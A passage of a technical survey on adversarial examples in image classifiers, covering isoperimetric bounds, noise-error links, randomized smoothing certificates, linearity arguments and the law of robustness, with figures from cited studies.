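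On VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32×32 pixels to 2.91 at 96×96 pixels, so the typical side shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. The average λ also rose from 0.82 to 2.27 on Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 on ResynthDB.

These exponents make the cube theorem useless. If a class fits into a box, its peak density is at least the reciprocal of the box's volume, which is e^(λn). For VegSeed at 32 pixels and a mean squared error of 10⁻⁴, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is then about −10^1066. The bound becomes informative only when the allowed mean squared error exceeds roughly λ/π, here 0.25, which is enough for an attacker to replace any picture with plain grey.

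The exponents are rough. A box has zero volume unless there are more pictures than dimensions. A 96×96 colour picture has 27,648 dimensions, but VegSeed has only 300 pictures of each seed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore flipped, rotated, cropped, filtered and compressed the originals until they had at least 30,000 pictures per class. But 300 originals vary in at most 299 directions, so in the other 99 per cent of directions the width of the box depends largely on the editing. The researchers describe the extra pictures as a numerical device.

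A box also looks too thin when there are barely more samples than dimensions. For independent, normally distributed samples, this effect would add about 0.4 to λ at 96 pixels and almost nothing at 32. It could explain part of the rise on VegSeed, but not most of it. But a class may fill only a small part of its box, which would make its true volume smaller than the box's.

The conclusion about the theorem probably still holds, because the bound would be informative at a mean squared error of 10⁻⁴ only if λ were below about 0.001.

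The boxes don't show whether the classes are separated. At 96 pixels, λ is 2.91 for an average VegSeed class and 2.31 for the whole set of seeds. Most of the localization is therefore common to all the pictures, as one would expect if neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. The class boxes are much smaller than the box around the whole set, but they could still overlap. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider separation generally intractable to test in real image distributions, so their study shows that the impossibility theorem does not apply, but it does not show that robust classifiers exist.

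### Attacks at several resolutions

The researchers then attacked 192 trained networks, one for each combination of four network designs, four picture sizes, three image sets and four defence options. The options were no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input and a program that removes noise from the input. The attack repeatedly adjusted a picture in the direction that most increased the network's error, and stopped at the first wrong answer. For each network, the researchers recorded the mean squared error at which the attack had succeeded on 90 per cent of the pictures that the network originally classified correctly.

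For the most robust network at each image size, this error fell roughly sixfold on Food-30 and more than twentyfold on ResynthDB as the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side. The table gives the error in millionths, along with the equivalent Euclidean distance. The last column shows what the distance at 400 pixels would have been if the mean squared error had stayed at its 64-pixel value.

| Image set | Mean squared error, 64 → 400 pixels | Euclidean distance, 64 → 400 pixels | Distance at constant error |
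|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 → 43 | 2.9 → 4.6 | 17.9 |
| Food-30 | 316 → 57 | 2.0 → 5.2 | 12.3 |
| ResynthDB | 71 → 3.1 | 0.9 → 1.2 | 5.8 |

Networks are easier to fool on the larger pictures when the change to the picture is measured by mean squared error, but harder when it is measured by Euclidean distance. The number of coordinates grows 39-fold between the two sizes, so the same Euclidean distance at 400 pixels means a mean squared error 39 times smaller. The Euclidean distance needed to fool the network hardly changes on ResynthDB. It more than doubles on Food-30, but it would have had to rise about sixfold to keep the mean squared error the same.

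Mean squared error is the more relevant measure for an attacker who wants to avoid notice. On Food-30, the typical change to each number fell from 4.5 brightness steps out of 255 to 1.9. Mean squared error is also a fair way to compare the networks, because a classifier for 256-pixel pictures could average each block of 4 by 4 pixels and then use a 64-pixel network. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared error of a change, so this classifier would be about as robust as the small network. More coordinates therefore don't force a classifier to become more fragile per pixel. Yet the best 256-pixel network on Food-30 was fooled at less than a third of the small network's error.

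Euclidean distance is the measure to use when comparing the results with the cube theorem. If the Food-30 pictures filled the cube evenly, practically none could withstand a change of 5.2. Yet a tenth of the correctly classified pictures withstood the attack up to that distance at 400 pixels. (An attack can miss a smaller change that would have worked, but it would have to miss one for almost every picture in that tenth.)

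The size of the fall also depends on which networks are compared. The most robust network on VegSeed was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 at the larger sizes, both with adversarial training. The best results fell 15-fold, but the ResNet-50's results fell less than sixfold. In some cases, training mattered more than resolution. On Food-30, adversarial training increased the error a ResNet-50 could withstand by a factor of 23 at 64 pixels and 33 at 400 pixels.

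Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also extended the cube theorem to targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses which wrong label the classifier gives. They assumed that every label covers at least a fixed share V₀ of the cube. Reaching the chosen label then takes at most an extra Euclidean distance of about √(ln(1/V₀)/π), whatever the dimension. For V₀ = 1/30, that is about 1.04, which becomes negligible per pixel as the number of pixels grows.

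The experiments only partly match the predicted trend. On Food-30, a targeted attack needed 3.6 times the mean squared error of an untargeted one at 64 pixels and 2.6 times at 400, which seems to fit the prediction. But the extra Euclidean distance it needed rose from 1.7 to 3.2, and on ResynthDB the ratio of mean squared errors fell and then rose again. Even the results that agree with the extended theorem are weak evidence for its explanation, because the theorem assumes that classes have bounded density, which the researchers' own volume estimates contradict. The results leave open whether networks are easier to fool with larger pictures because of the geometry of the space, the structure of the pictures or the design of the networks.

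## What do errors under random noise imply about adversarial examples?

We can learn little about photographs from the impossibility theorems, but theorems about random noise do apply when an experimenter adds that noise to a photograph. Suppose we make many copies of one photograph and add Gaussian noise to each, meaning that every pixel value gets an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

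### Noisy copies lie close to errors

Suppose a network misclassifies a share μ of the copies, and μ is less than half. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, expanding the error region by a Euclidean distance ε makes it cover at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

of the copies. This is the half-space formula from the previous section, with the noise level in place of the spread of the data. The expression reaches one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), so at least half of the copies lie within that distance of an error. (Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative here, so the distance is positive.)

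Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the example of noise with σ = 0.1 and an error rate μ of 1 per cent. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so a typical noisy copy of a picture is within 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, of an error, even though the network gets 99 of every 100 copies right. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the length of the noise is about σ√150,528, or 39, which is about 170 times that limit. For a 32 by 32 picture the limit is still 0.23, but the length of the noise is only 5.5.

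To move the errors farther from the copies, raising the limit from 0.23 to 1 at the same noise level, the network would have to misclassify no more than about one copy in 10²³. Real networks make far more errors. One that Ford and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9 per cent of noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5 per cent of noisy test pictures.

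The nearby errors are also ordinary mistakes, rather than cases where the image's true class has changed. Ford and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it differs from the clean photograph's label, and a further change of 0.23 hardly alters what a noisy picture shows.

### From the copies to the clean photograph

The inequality does not cover the clean photograph, because the noisy copies are practically never near it. With σ = 0.1 and 150,528 numbers per image, almost all the copies are at a distance between 38.5 and 39.1 from the original.

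Suppose the network is wrong on every picture more than 38.96 from the clean photograph and right on all others. About 1 per cent of the noisy copies fall in this error region, and a typical copy is 0.16 from it, which satisfies the inequality, but the clean photograph is 38.96 from the nearest error. A tiny pocket of errors next to the photograph would instead make the photograph easy to attack, although random noise would almost never hit it. Without some assumption about the shape of the error region, the error rate in noise gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the clean photograph's distance from the nearest error.

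The simplest assumption is that the boundary of the error region is flat. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can then move a copy across it, and that part is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If a share μ of the copies cross, the boundary is exactly −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the clean photograph. This gives 0.23 again, but now for the photograph itself.

### How flat are real boundaries?

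Ford and colleagues tested this prediction on networks for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassifies 1 per cent of the noisy copies. If the boundary were flat, its distance from the picture would be 2.33 times that noise level. They compared that distance with the distance to the nearest error that an attack program could find.

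Most pictures were close to the prediction, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noisy pictures. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. (The program searched only up to a distance of 1, so the comparison cannot show larger deviations.)

These plots show medians over groups of 50 pictures, and single pictures can behave differently. In one ImageNet example, the network labelled 0.1 per cent of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. At that error rate, a flat boundary would be 0.25 from the original picture, and an attack aimed at that label succeeded at 0.19. But an attack allowed any wrong label reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. A prediction based on one wrong label can therefore greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error.

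Another experiment by Ford and colleagues is good evidence against a distant shell of errors, at least for one CIFAR-10 picture. They averaged many misclassified noisy copies of the picture. Averaging cancels most of the noise, so the result was only 0.33 from the clean picture, whereas a typical copy was about 2.8 away. The network still misclassified the average. If the errors had formed a shell, the average would have fallen inside it, where the network classifies correctly.

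Ford and colleagues also attacked the noisy copies. For all five networks, the distances to the errors they found were close to the limit set by the isoperimetric inequality. An attack can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be somewhat smaller. The distances were larger for the adversarially trained network mainly because it made fewer errors in noise.

The pattern did not hold on MNIST. An adversarially trained network withstood small L∞ changes but classified only 78.2 per cent of digits correctly under noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9 per cent for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network learning to threshold each pixel, which suits black-and-white digits. Thresholding removes small changes but makes the network's decision boundary far from flat.

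For natural photographs, measuring accuracy under random noise is an easy way to check a proposed defence. Ford and colleagues did this for several published ImageNet defences that attackers had already broken, and none of the defences had improved accuracy under noise.

### Why a noise test can miss an attack

Passing a noise test is much weaker evidence that a classifier resists adversarial attacks than failing one is that it is vulnerable. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found successful attacks on 94.2 per cent of the ImageNet pictures they tried with a standard ResNet-50. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each of the successfully attacked pictures, with each change up to ten times as long as the attack. Only 2.5 per cent of these pictures were misclassified under any of the random changes.

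This seems to contradict Ford and colleagues, who found that errors under random noise and adversarial examples are linked. The length of the noise explains the difference. A random change spreads its length over 150,528 perpendicular directions, and only one of them leads straight to a flat boundary. If the boundary is a distance ε away, a random change of length 10ε typically moves the picture towards or away from it by only about 0.026ε.

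Sutton and colleagues prove that if random changes are spread evenly over a ball of radius δ in d dimensions, the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2).

With δ = 10ε and d = 150,528, the probability that a noisy copy crosses the flat boundary is less than 1 in 10³²⁸. Even noise ten times as long as the attack would therefore almost never reveal such a boundary on pictures of this size. For 1 per cent of the copies to cross, the noise would have to be about 167 times as long as the attack.

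On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, random changes up to ten times as long as the attack fooled the networks on about 41 per cent of the attackable test pictures. By the formula, though, 2,000 tries per picture should succeed on at most about one picture in 5,000. The boundaries may bend towards the pictures, or the attacks may have been longer than necessary. If each attack was 60 per cent too long, a flat boundary would account for the whole 41 per cent.

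Ford and colleagues found that training with noise moderately improved robustness, whereas Sutton and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 it improved robustness little and greatly reduced accuracy.

### Turning noise into a guarantee

The same geometry can protect a classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replace the network's single answer with a vote. A program makes many noisy copies of the input, runs the network on each one, and returns the most common label. If the winning label has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has p_B, no change with a Euclidean length below

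R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the winner.

In the two-class proof, moving the photograph by a distance t moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. A half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the move loses more of the cloud than any other region that held the same share p_A before the move. Its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − t/σ), which stays above one half as long as t is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This bound is the best possible, because any longer move changes the winning class for some network with the same two probabilities.

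For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels 99 per cent of the copies "cat" and the rest "dog". Then R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16, while the noise in a 224 by 224 picture has a length of about 194. This guarantee holds whatever the shape of the network's boundary. But it applies only to the vote, so the network's answer on the clean photograph may still be easy to change.

A program can only estimate the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per picture, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture and left at most a 0.1 per cent chance of a false guarantee. Even if every copy gets the same label, that many copies support a radius of only about 3.8σ. Their results on ImageNet were:

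| Noise level σ | Correct on unchanged pictures | Guaranteed Euclidean radius | Correct with guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

Sutton and colleagues argue that certifying robustness with random noise may take exponentially many samples. That is true if the noise is only a fixed number of times longer than the attack. In randomized smoothing, the noise's standard deviation in each coordinate, σ, is about as large as the certified radius. The whole noise vector is therefore hundreds of times longer than the attack, and 100,000 samples are enough.

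### The barrier for per-pixel guarantees

Many attacks limit the L∞ norm of the change instead of its Euclidean length. A change with L∞ norm ε can have a Euclidean length as large as ε√d, so a smoothing guarantee with Euclidean radius R covers all L∞ changes only up to R/√d. In the cat example, the radius of 1.16 corresponds to an L∞ limit of 0.003, or about three quarters of one brightness step on a 255-step scale.

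Guaranteeing the usual 8 steps with the same 99 per cent vote would require a σ of 0.75 for a 32 by 32 picture and 5.2 for a 224 by 224 one. The second value is more than five times the range from black to white.

A different kind of noise would not help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves this for noise that is symmetric, continuous, and drawn independently from the same distribution for every number. The paper considers a network that adds up all the numbers in the picture and compares the total with a threshold. Changing every number by ε shifts the total by dε, but the noise in the total has a standard deviation of σ√d. An attacker can therefore change the vote with an ε of the order of σ/√d. In the cat example, the paper's bound implies that no such noise can guarantee more than 2.3 brightness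 steps, compared with three quarters of a step for the Gaussian guarantee.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, extended the barrier to every noise distribution, including those in which the errors in different pixels depend on each other. Their proof has four steps:

1. The guarantee must hold for every network, including one designed to distinguish the noise from the same noise shifted by an allowed change. The original and shifted noise must therefore overlap.
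2. To overlap with its shifted version, the noise must be spread out along the direction of the shift by an amount comparable to the length of the shift.
3. There are at least d/2 mutually perpendicular changes that alter no number by more than ε but have a Euclidean length of at least ε√(d/2).
4. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared spreads in these directions add up, so the average variance per number must be at least of the order of ε²d.

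The standard deviation per number must therefore grow in proportion to √d, as it does for Gaussian noise. Blum and colleagues conclude that as d grows, the noise will eventually hide the picture.

That conclusion needs a qualification, because a larger version of the same picture can tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues make this point about Euclidean guarantees, and the block-averaging argument from the previous section extends it to per-pixel ones. Averaging 7 by 7 pixel blocks turns a 224 by 224 picture with noise of 5.2 into a 32 by 32 picture with noise of 0.75, so the larger picture can have the same guarantee as the smaller one if the smaller one is recognisable at that noise level. But 0.75 is too high for the smaller pictures. At just 0.25, the CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained on noise was right 62 per cent of the time.

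The barrier applies only to guarantees based solely on the votes. It does not rule out a network that withstands per-pixel changes, and a method that examines the network's weights might certify more.

### Guarantees in 2025 and 2026

Recent smoothing systems remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, use a diffusion model, a network trained to estimate the noise in a picture. Its estimates are imperfect, so the cleaned copies differ from the photographs that the classifier was trained on. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore search for the noise that makes the cleaned copies hardest to classify, and train the classifier on those copies. This gave the best Euclidean guarantees at the time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues' formula still applies,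 because the diffusion model and the classifier together form the network whose predictions are counted as votes.

Robustness can also be guaranteed without noise. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build a network whose layers never increase the Euclidean distance between two inputs. A small change to the picture can then change the scores only slightly, so it cannot alter the winning label if that label's lead is large enough. This guarantee is certain and needs no sampling. With two billion parameters, the network was correct with a guarantee on 41.2 per cent of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.14, and on 22.4 per cent at a radius of 1. The second figure is still below the 37 per cent that Cohen and colleagues reached with smoothing in 2019.

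Smoothing guarantees also depend on counting every noisy copy, including those discarded before the vote. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examines systems that discard some copies, for instance those on which the network is unsure. If a system discards nine copies in ten and labels 90 per cent of the rest "cat", only 9 per cent of all the copies are both kept and labelled "cat". Putting 90 per cent into the formula can give a false guarantee, because altering the photograph also changes which copies the system discards.

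In Khilji and colleagues' simplest example, the input is a single number, the label depends on its sign, and σ is 1. The system keeps only noisy copies below −1 or above 1. For an input of −0.1, 57.6 per cent of the kept copies are negative, so the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the vote changes at zero, which is 0.1 away. They also found label changes inside the supposedly safe radius of a published system that filters by confidence. Calculating each label's share of all the copies, including the discarded ones, corrects the error. In the one-number example, this gives a radius of exactly 0.1.

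## Why do trained classifiers become easier to fool as images get larger?

The isoperimetric theorems limit every possible classifier, but photographs don't meet their assumptions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that trained networks still become easier to fool per pixel as photographs get larger. Other possible explanations involve the networks themselves, starting with how a classifier adds up its inputs.

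### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, began with a linear classifier, which multiplies each of an image's n numbers by a weight, adds up the products, and chooses a label by the sign of the total. An attacker who may change each number by at most ε can increase the total most by raising every number with a positive weight and lowering every number with a negative one. If the weights have an average absolute value of m, the total rises by εmn. This increase grows with n while the L∞ norm of the change stays at ε, so in a large enough image, invisible changes can add up to a large effect.

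Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. Suppose an image has n = 3,072 numbers and the weights are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√n. An attack that changes each number by 8/255 moves the weighted sum by about 1.4, whereas raising or lowering each number by 8/255 at random typically moves it by 0.03.

For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the gradient, which gives the rate at which the network's error changes with each pixel value. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the error. At ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s from 1.6 to 99 per cent, and a nonlinear network that classifies all ten digits got 89.4 per cent of attacked digits wrong. Training on attacked digits cut the nonlinear network's error rate under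 attack to 17.9 per cent, but training on digits with random changes of ±0.25 cut it only to 86.2 per cent.

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a simple attack as evidence that deep networks behave almost linearly. But a change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so people can easily see these attacks, even if they can still read the digits.

### When does the effect grow with the picture?

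εmn may not grow in proportion to n, because m usually depends on n too. The scale of the weights is also arbitrary, since doubling all of them changes no label. The useful quantity is therefore the attack's effect relative to the total before the attack.

If a picture's pixel values have a typical size of 0.5, the random weights above typically give the unchanged picture a total about 0.5 above or below zero for any n, because the products mostly cancel. An attack of 8/255 moves that total by 1.4 when n is 3,072 and by 9.7 when n is 150,528, so its relative effect grows as √n. But if a classifier compares a picture's average brightness with a threshold, every weight is 1/n, and the same attack moves the average by 0.03 for any n.

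In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected to the linearity argument on the grounds that, if the weights and pixels of a larger picture keep the same pattern, the classifier's weighted sum grows as fast as the attack's effect. They tested this by enlarging 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side, which multiplied the dimension by 51, and training a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers got 2.7 per cent of the digits wrong. Fooling them on 99 per cent of the digits took a Euclidean change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

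They also devised a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each picture is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the noise and gives equal weight to every pixel in the right half, so an attacker has to turn that half grey to change the answer, and people would then be unsure of the class too. Linear behaviour in 10,000 dimensions therefore makes a classifier fragile only if the weights also respond strongly to something other than the real difference between the classes.

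### Networks with random weights

Before training, the weights are independent of the images. Programs usually draw them at random with a variance inversely proportional to each neuron's number of inputs, which keeps signals from vanishing or exploding across layers. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that the vulnerability of a single neuron with d inputs then grows as √d, as in the random-weight case above. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d because they did not account for the weights getting smaller as d grows.

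The same rule holds for deep networks of ReLUs, neurons that output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. About half the neurons in a layer output zero for any given picture, and the usual starting weights have twice the variance to compensate. This keeps the Euclidean length of the output's gradient independent of d. Each of the gradient's d coordinates then has a typical size proportional to 1/√d. The effect of a small L∞ attack depends on the sum of their absolute values, which is proportional to √d.

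Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for fully connected and convolutional networks, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. Architecture therefore matters little at the start of training, though averaging neighbouring values between layers makes the gradients smaller. The theorem doesn't cover residual networks such as ResNet-50, in which layers add their input to their output.

A large gradient does not prove that another label is near, because the gradient may change along the way. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied random networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that, for any fixed picture x and almost any draw of the weights, following the gradient nevertheless flips the sign of the output within about ‖x‖/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ‖x‖ is the picture's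 Euclidean length. The theorem holds for any distribution of pictures, so it applies even to tasks for which a robust classifier exists.

An image's length ‖x‖ grows as √d, so ‖x‖/√d is the typical size of its pixel values. If that size is 0.5, the distance is about 0.5 at any resolution, which is 1.8 per cent of the length of a 32 by 32 colour image but only 0.26 per cent of the length of a 224 by 224 one.

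Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, remove the condition that layers must shrink, provided the number of layers is fixed. They first show that the output at x is small compared with the gradient's length times ‖x‖, just as two random directions have a small inner product. They then show that the gradient hardly changes within a fairly large ball around x, so the network is nearly linear there and a short step along the gradient flips the output's sign. If the number of layers instead grows as a suitable power of d, the random network's output is almost constant, so there is no other label to reach.

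The proof of the main theorem assumes that the narrowest layer has at least about (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) neurons, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the width of the widest layer and C is an unspecified constant. With C = 1, one hidden layer and a widest layer of 3,072 neurons, the minimum is about 10²¹⁷ neurons. The theorem therefore describes a limit, and any evidence that it matches real networks has to come from experiments.

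A ReLU network is exactly linear within small regions of its input space and has a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their fast-gradient-sign versions lie in different regions, with more kinks between them than along a random direction. The network is therefore not exactly linear between the two images. It can still be nearly linear, because many small kinks can leave the gradient almost unchanged, as Bartlett and colleagues proved for random networks.

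These theorems do explain why one simple gradient step finds adversarial examples in random networks. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022), which proves this for many kinds of neuron, points out that isoperimetry explains only why such examples are common.

Random weights are, however, a questionable model of trained ones. An untrained network's label is effectively random, and nothing keeps its output away from zero. Training aligns the weights with the images, which pushes the outputs for different classes apart. This is how Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers avoided the √n growth. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

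Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on networks trained to tell even digits from odd ones. They scaled each image vector to length 28, so that ‖x‖/√d was 1, and found adversarial examples within a few units of most digits. That distance is the right order of magnitude, but a test at one image size cannot show how the distance changes with dimension.

### The same pictures with more pixels

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the MNIST digits to isolate the effect of dimension, replacing each pixel with a b by b block of copies. The enlarged images have b² times as many coordinates but no new information.

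They proved that the unavoidable risk stays the same if the attack grows with the picture. If every classifier for the original digits fails on at least a share p of a class under Euclidean changes of size ε, then every classifier for the enlarged digits fails on at least a share p under changes of size bε, and the reverse also holds. The proof turns a classifier for either size into one for the other:

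1. Given a classifier for large pictures, build one for small pictures by copying each pixel b² times first. Copying multiplies the Euclidean length of any change by b, so if the small classifier fails at ε, the large one fails at bε.
2. Given a classifier for small pictures, build one for large pictures by averaging each block first. Averaging divides the length of a change by at least b, so if the large classifier fails at bε, the small one fails at ε.

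Shafahi and colleagues say that the peak density of the enlarged classes rises just fast enough to cancel the effect of dimension in their cube theorem. But for exact copies the density is infinite, so the theorem gives no useful bound. The copying and averaging proof is sound without that theorem.

Their experiments used pictures of digits at 28, 56 and 112 pixels a side. Doubling the side length should double the Euclidean change a classifier can withstand, but after ordinary training, the classifiers for larger pictures withstood less than those for the original digits. After adversarial training, the curve of failures against attack size became twice as wide each time the side length doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifiers.

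Shafahi and colleagues suspect that the adversarially trained classifiers were close to the fundamental limit. The doubling is weak evidence for that, because even a poor classifier would show it if it averaged the blocks first. The earlier search for slowly growing regions also showed that far lower risk under Euclidean attacks is geometrically possible on MNIST. The experiment does show that classifiers were so easy to fool on the larger images partly because of ordinary training, not dimension alone.

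This can happen in a network with a fully connected first layer. In clean pictures, the copies of a pixel always have equal values, so ordinary gradient descent changes their weights by equal amounts, and the random differences between their initial weights remain. These differences have no effect on clean pictures, but an attacker can use them by changing the copies separately. Adversarial training can reduce the differences because it includes pictures in which the copies differ.

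Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10 images, enlarging them from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side. They trained convolutional networks with similar structures and the same number of parameters at every size. Accuracy on unperturbed images did not depend on size. After ordinary training, the sum of the gradient's absolute values still grew as √d, and vulnerability grew with it. Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth, which disappeared at about the strength where accuracy began to fall. Among adversarially trained networks of equal accuracy, those for large images were about as vulnerable as those for small ones.

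The same experiments suggest why a theory of networks with random weights can help predict how trained networks behave. During training, the gradients shrank on the training pictures but grew on test pictures, and the gap between them grew in proportion to √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training pictures, a network tends to return to the gradients it had before training. They also found that long training kept improving test accuracy slightly but made the networks much easier to fool.

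Real high-resolution photographs contain detail that images enlarged by copying pixels lack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues again found that vulnerability grew with dimension on a 12-class set of 256-pixel photographs. But adversarial training gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on reduced versions, so the networks made some use of the extra detail. These attacks changed each pixel value by only 0.08 per cent of the brightness range, a fifth of one step on a scale from 0 to 255, so the result may not extend to larger attacks.

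The content of the images also affects how easily a classifier is fooled. Digits enlarged to 56 pixels a side have 3,136 coordinates, about as many as the 3,072 in CIFAR-10 photographs, and both sets have ten classes. Yet Shafahi and colleagues found the CIFAR-10 classifiers far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the photographs being more spread out, but the almost pure black and white of the digits may also contribute to the difference.

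### How many parameters does a smooth fit need?

A network might also be fragile because it is too small. A model with about n parameters can usually match n training labels, but its output may have to change steeply between neighbouring examples. The Lipschitz constant L measures this steepness as the most the output can change per unit of Euclidean distance.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on a model's Lipschitz constant L when labels are noisy, meaning that the input does not fully determine them. If a model with p parameters fits n examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise level, L must be at least on the order of √(nd/p), ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming parameters of reasonable size. A smooth fit, with L around 1, therefore needs roughly n × d parameters.

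If the labels are coin tosses between +1 and −1, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take one function with Lipschitz constant L. By concentration of measure, it is nearly constant over almost all inputs, so it can't be close to +1 on a sizeable share of them and close to −1 on another. At least one of these two sets has a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²).
2. The examples are independent, so the function matches all n labels with a probability of at most about e^(−nd/L²).
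3. A model with p parameters can represent only about e^p functions that differ noticeably, again ignoring logarithms.
4. The chance that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is negligible unless p is at least about nd/L².

The first step depends on the distribution of the inputs. Bubeck and Sellke assume isoperimetry, which means that any function with Lipschitz constant L deviates from its average by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant. Points spread evenly over a sphere or a suitably scaled cube satisfy this with d equal to the number of coordinates and a moderate c. CIFAR-10 photographs are far less concentrated than points spread evenly over a cube. The theorem also allows a mixture of several distributions that each satisfy the condition, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that it holds for real pictures with a smaller "effective dimension".

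The law's prediction depends on the choice of that dimension. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates the intrinsic dimension of a class of photographs at about 20 for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table compares this estimate with the number of coordinates, using Bubeck and Sellke's figure of 14 million ImageNet images.

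| Pictures | Examples (n) | Dimension (d) | Parameters needed (n × d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 20 | 10⁶ |
| ImageNet | 14 million | 150,528 | 2.1 × 10¹² |
| ImageNet | 14 million | 20 | 2.8 × 10⁸ |

Bubeck and Sellke chose an intermediate value of d for ImageNet and estimated that a robust network would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. The robustly trained networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹, so Bubeck and Sellke raised the possibility that these networks weren't robust simply because they were too small. If d were 20, many of them would already have been large enough, and size would not explain why they weren't robust.

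Even the intrinsic dimension may be too high a figure to use in the theorem, which uses only the ratio d/c. If the data are normally distributed and distances are scaled so that the total variance is 1, this ratio is the total variance divided by the variance in the widest direction. A few dominant directions, such as overall brightness, can make this ratio smaller than the number of directions in which the pictures vary. Salvatore and colleagues also calculated the participation ratio, which counts directions according to their share of the variance, and got about 10 for a CIFAR-10 class. For normal data, d/c cannot exceed the participation ratio, so the requirement would be at most about 500,000 parameters.

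Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95 per cent at 3 million. If the effective dimension is 15 to 150, the law requires 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters, which overlaps with the upper part of the experimental range. They call the comparison highly speculative, partly because the experiments measured accuracy on attacked test digits, while the law concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant.

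Some models also fall outside the law. A small smooth model may fit the labels perfectly if they contain no noise. With noisy labels, training can stop before the model starts to fit the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which stopping early improved robustness.

### Larger networks and more training pictures

The law gives a minimum size, and exceeding it doesn't guarantee robustness. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much size helps in practice. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures made by image generators. They then fitted the loss with the formula

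A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

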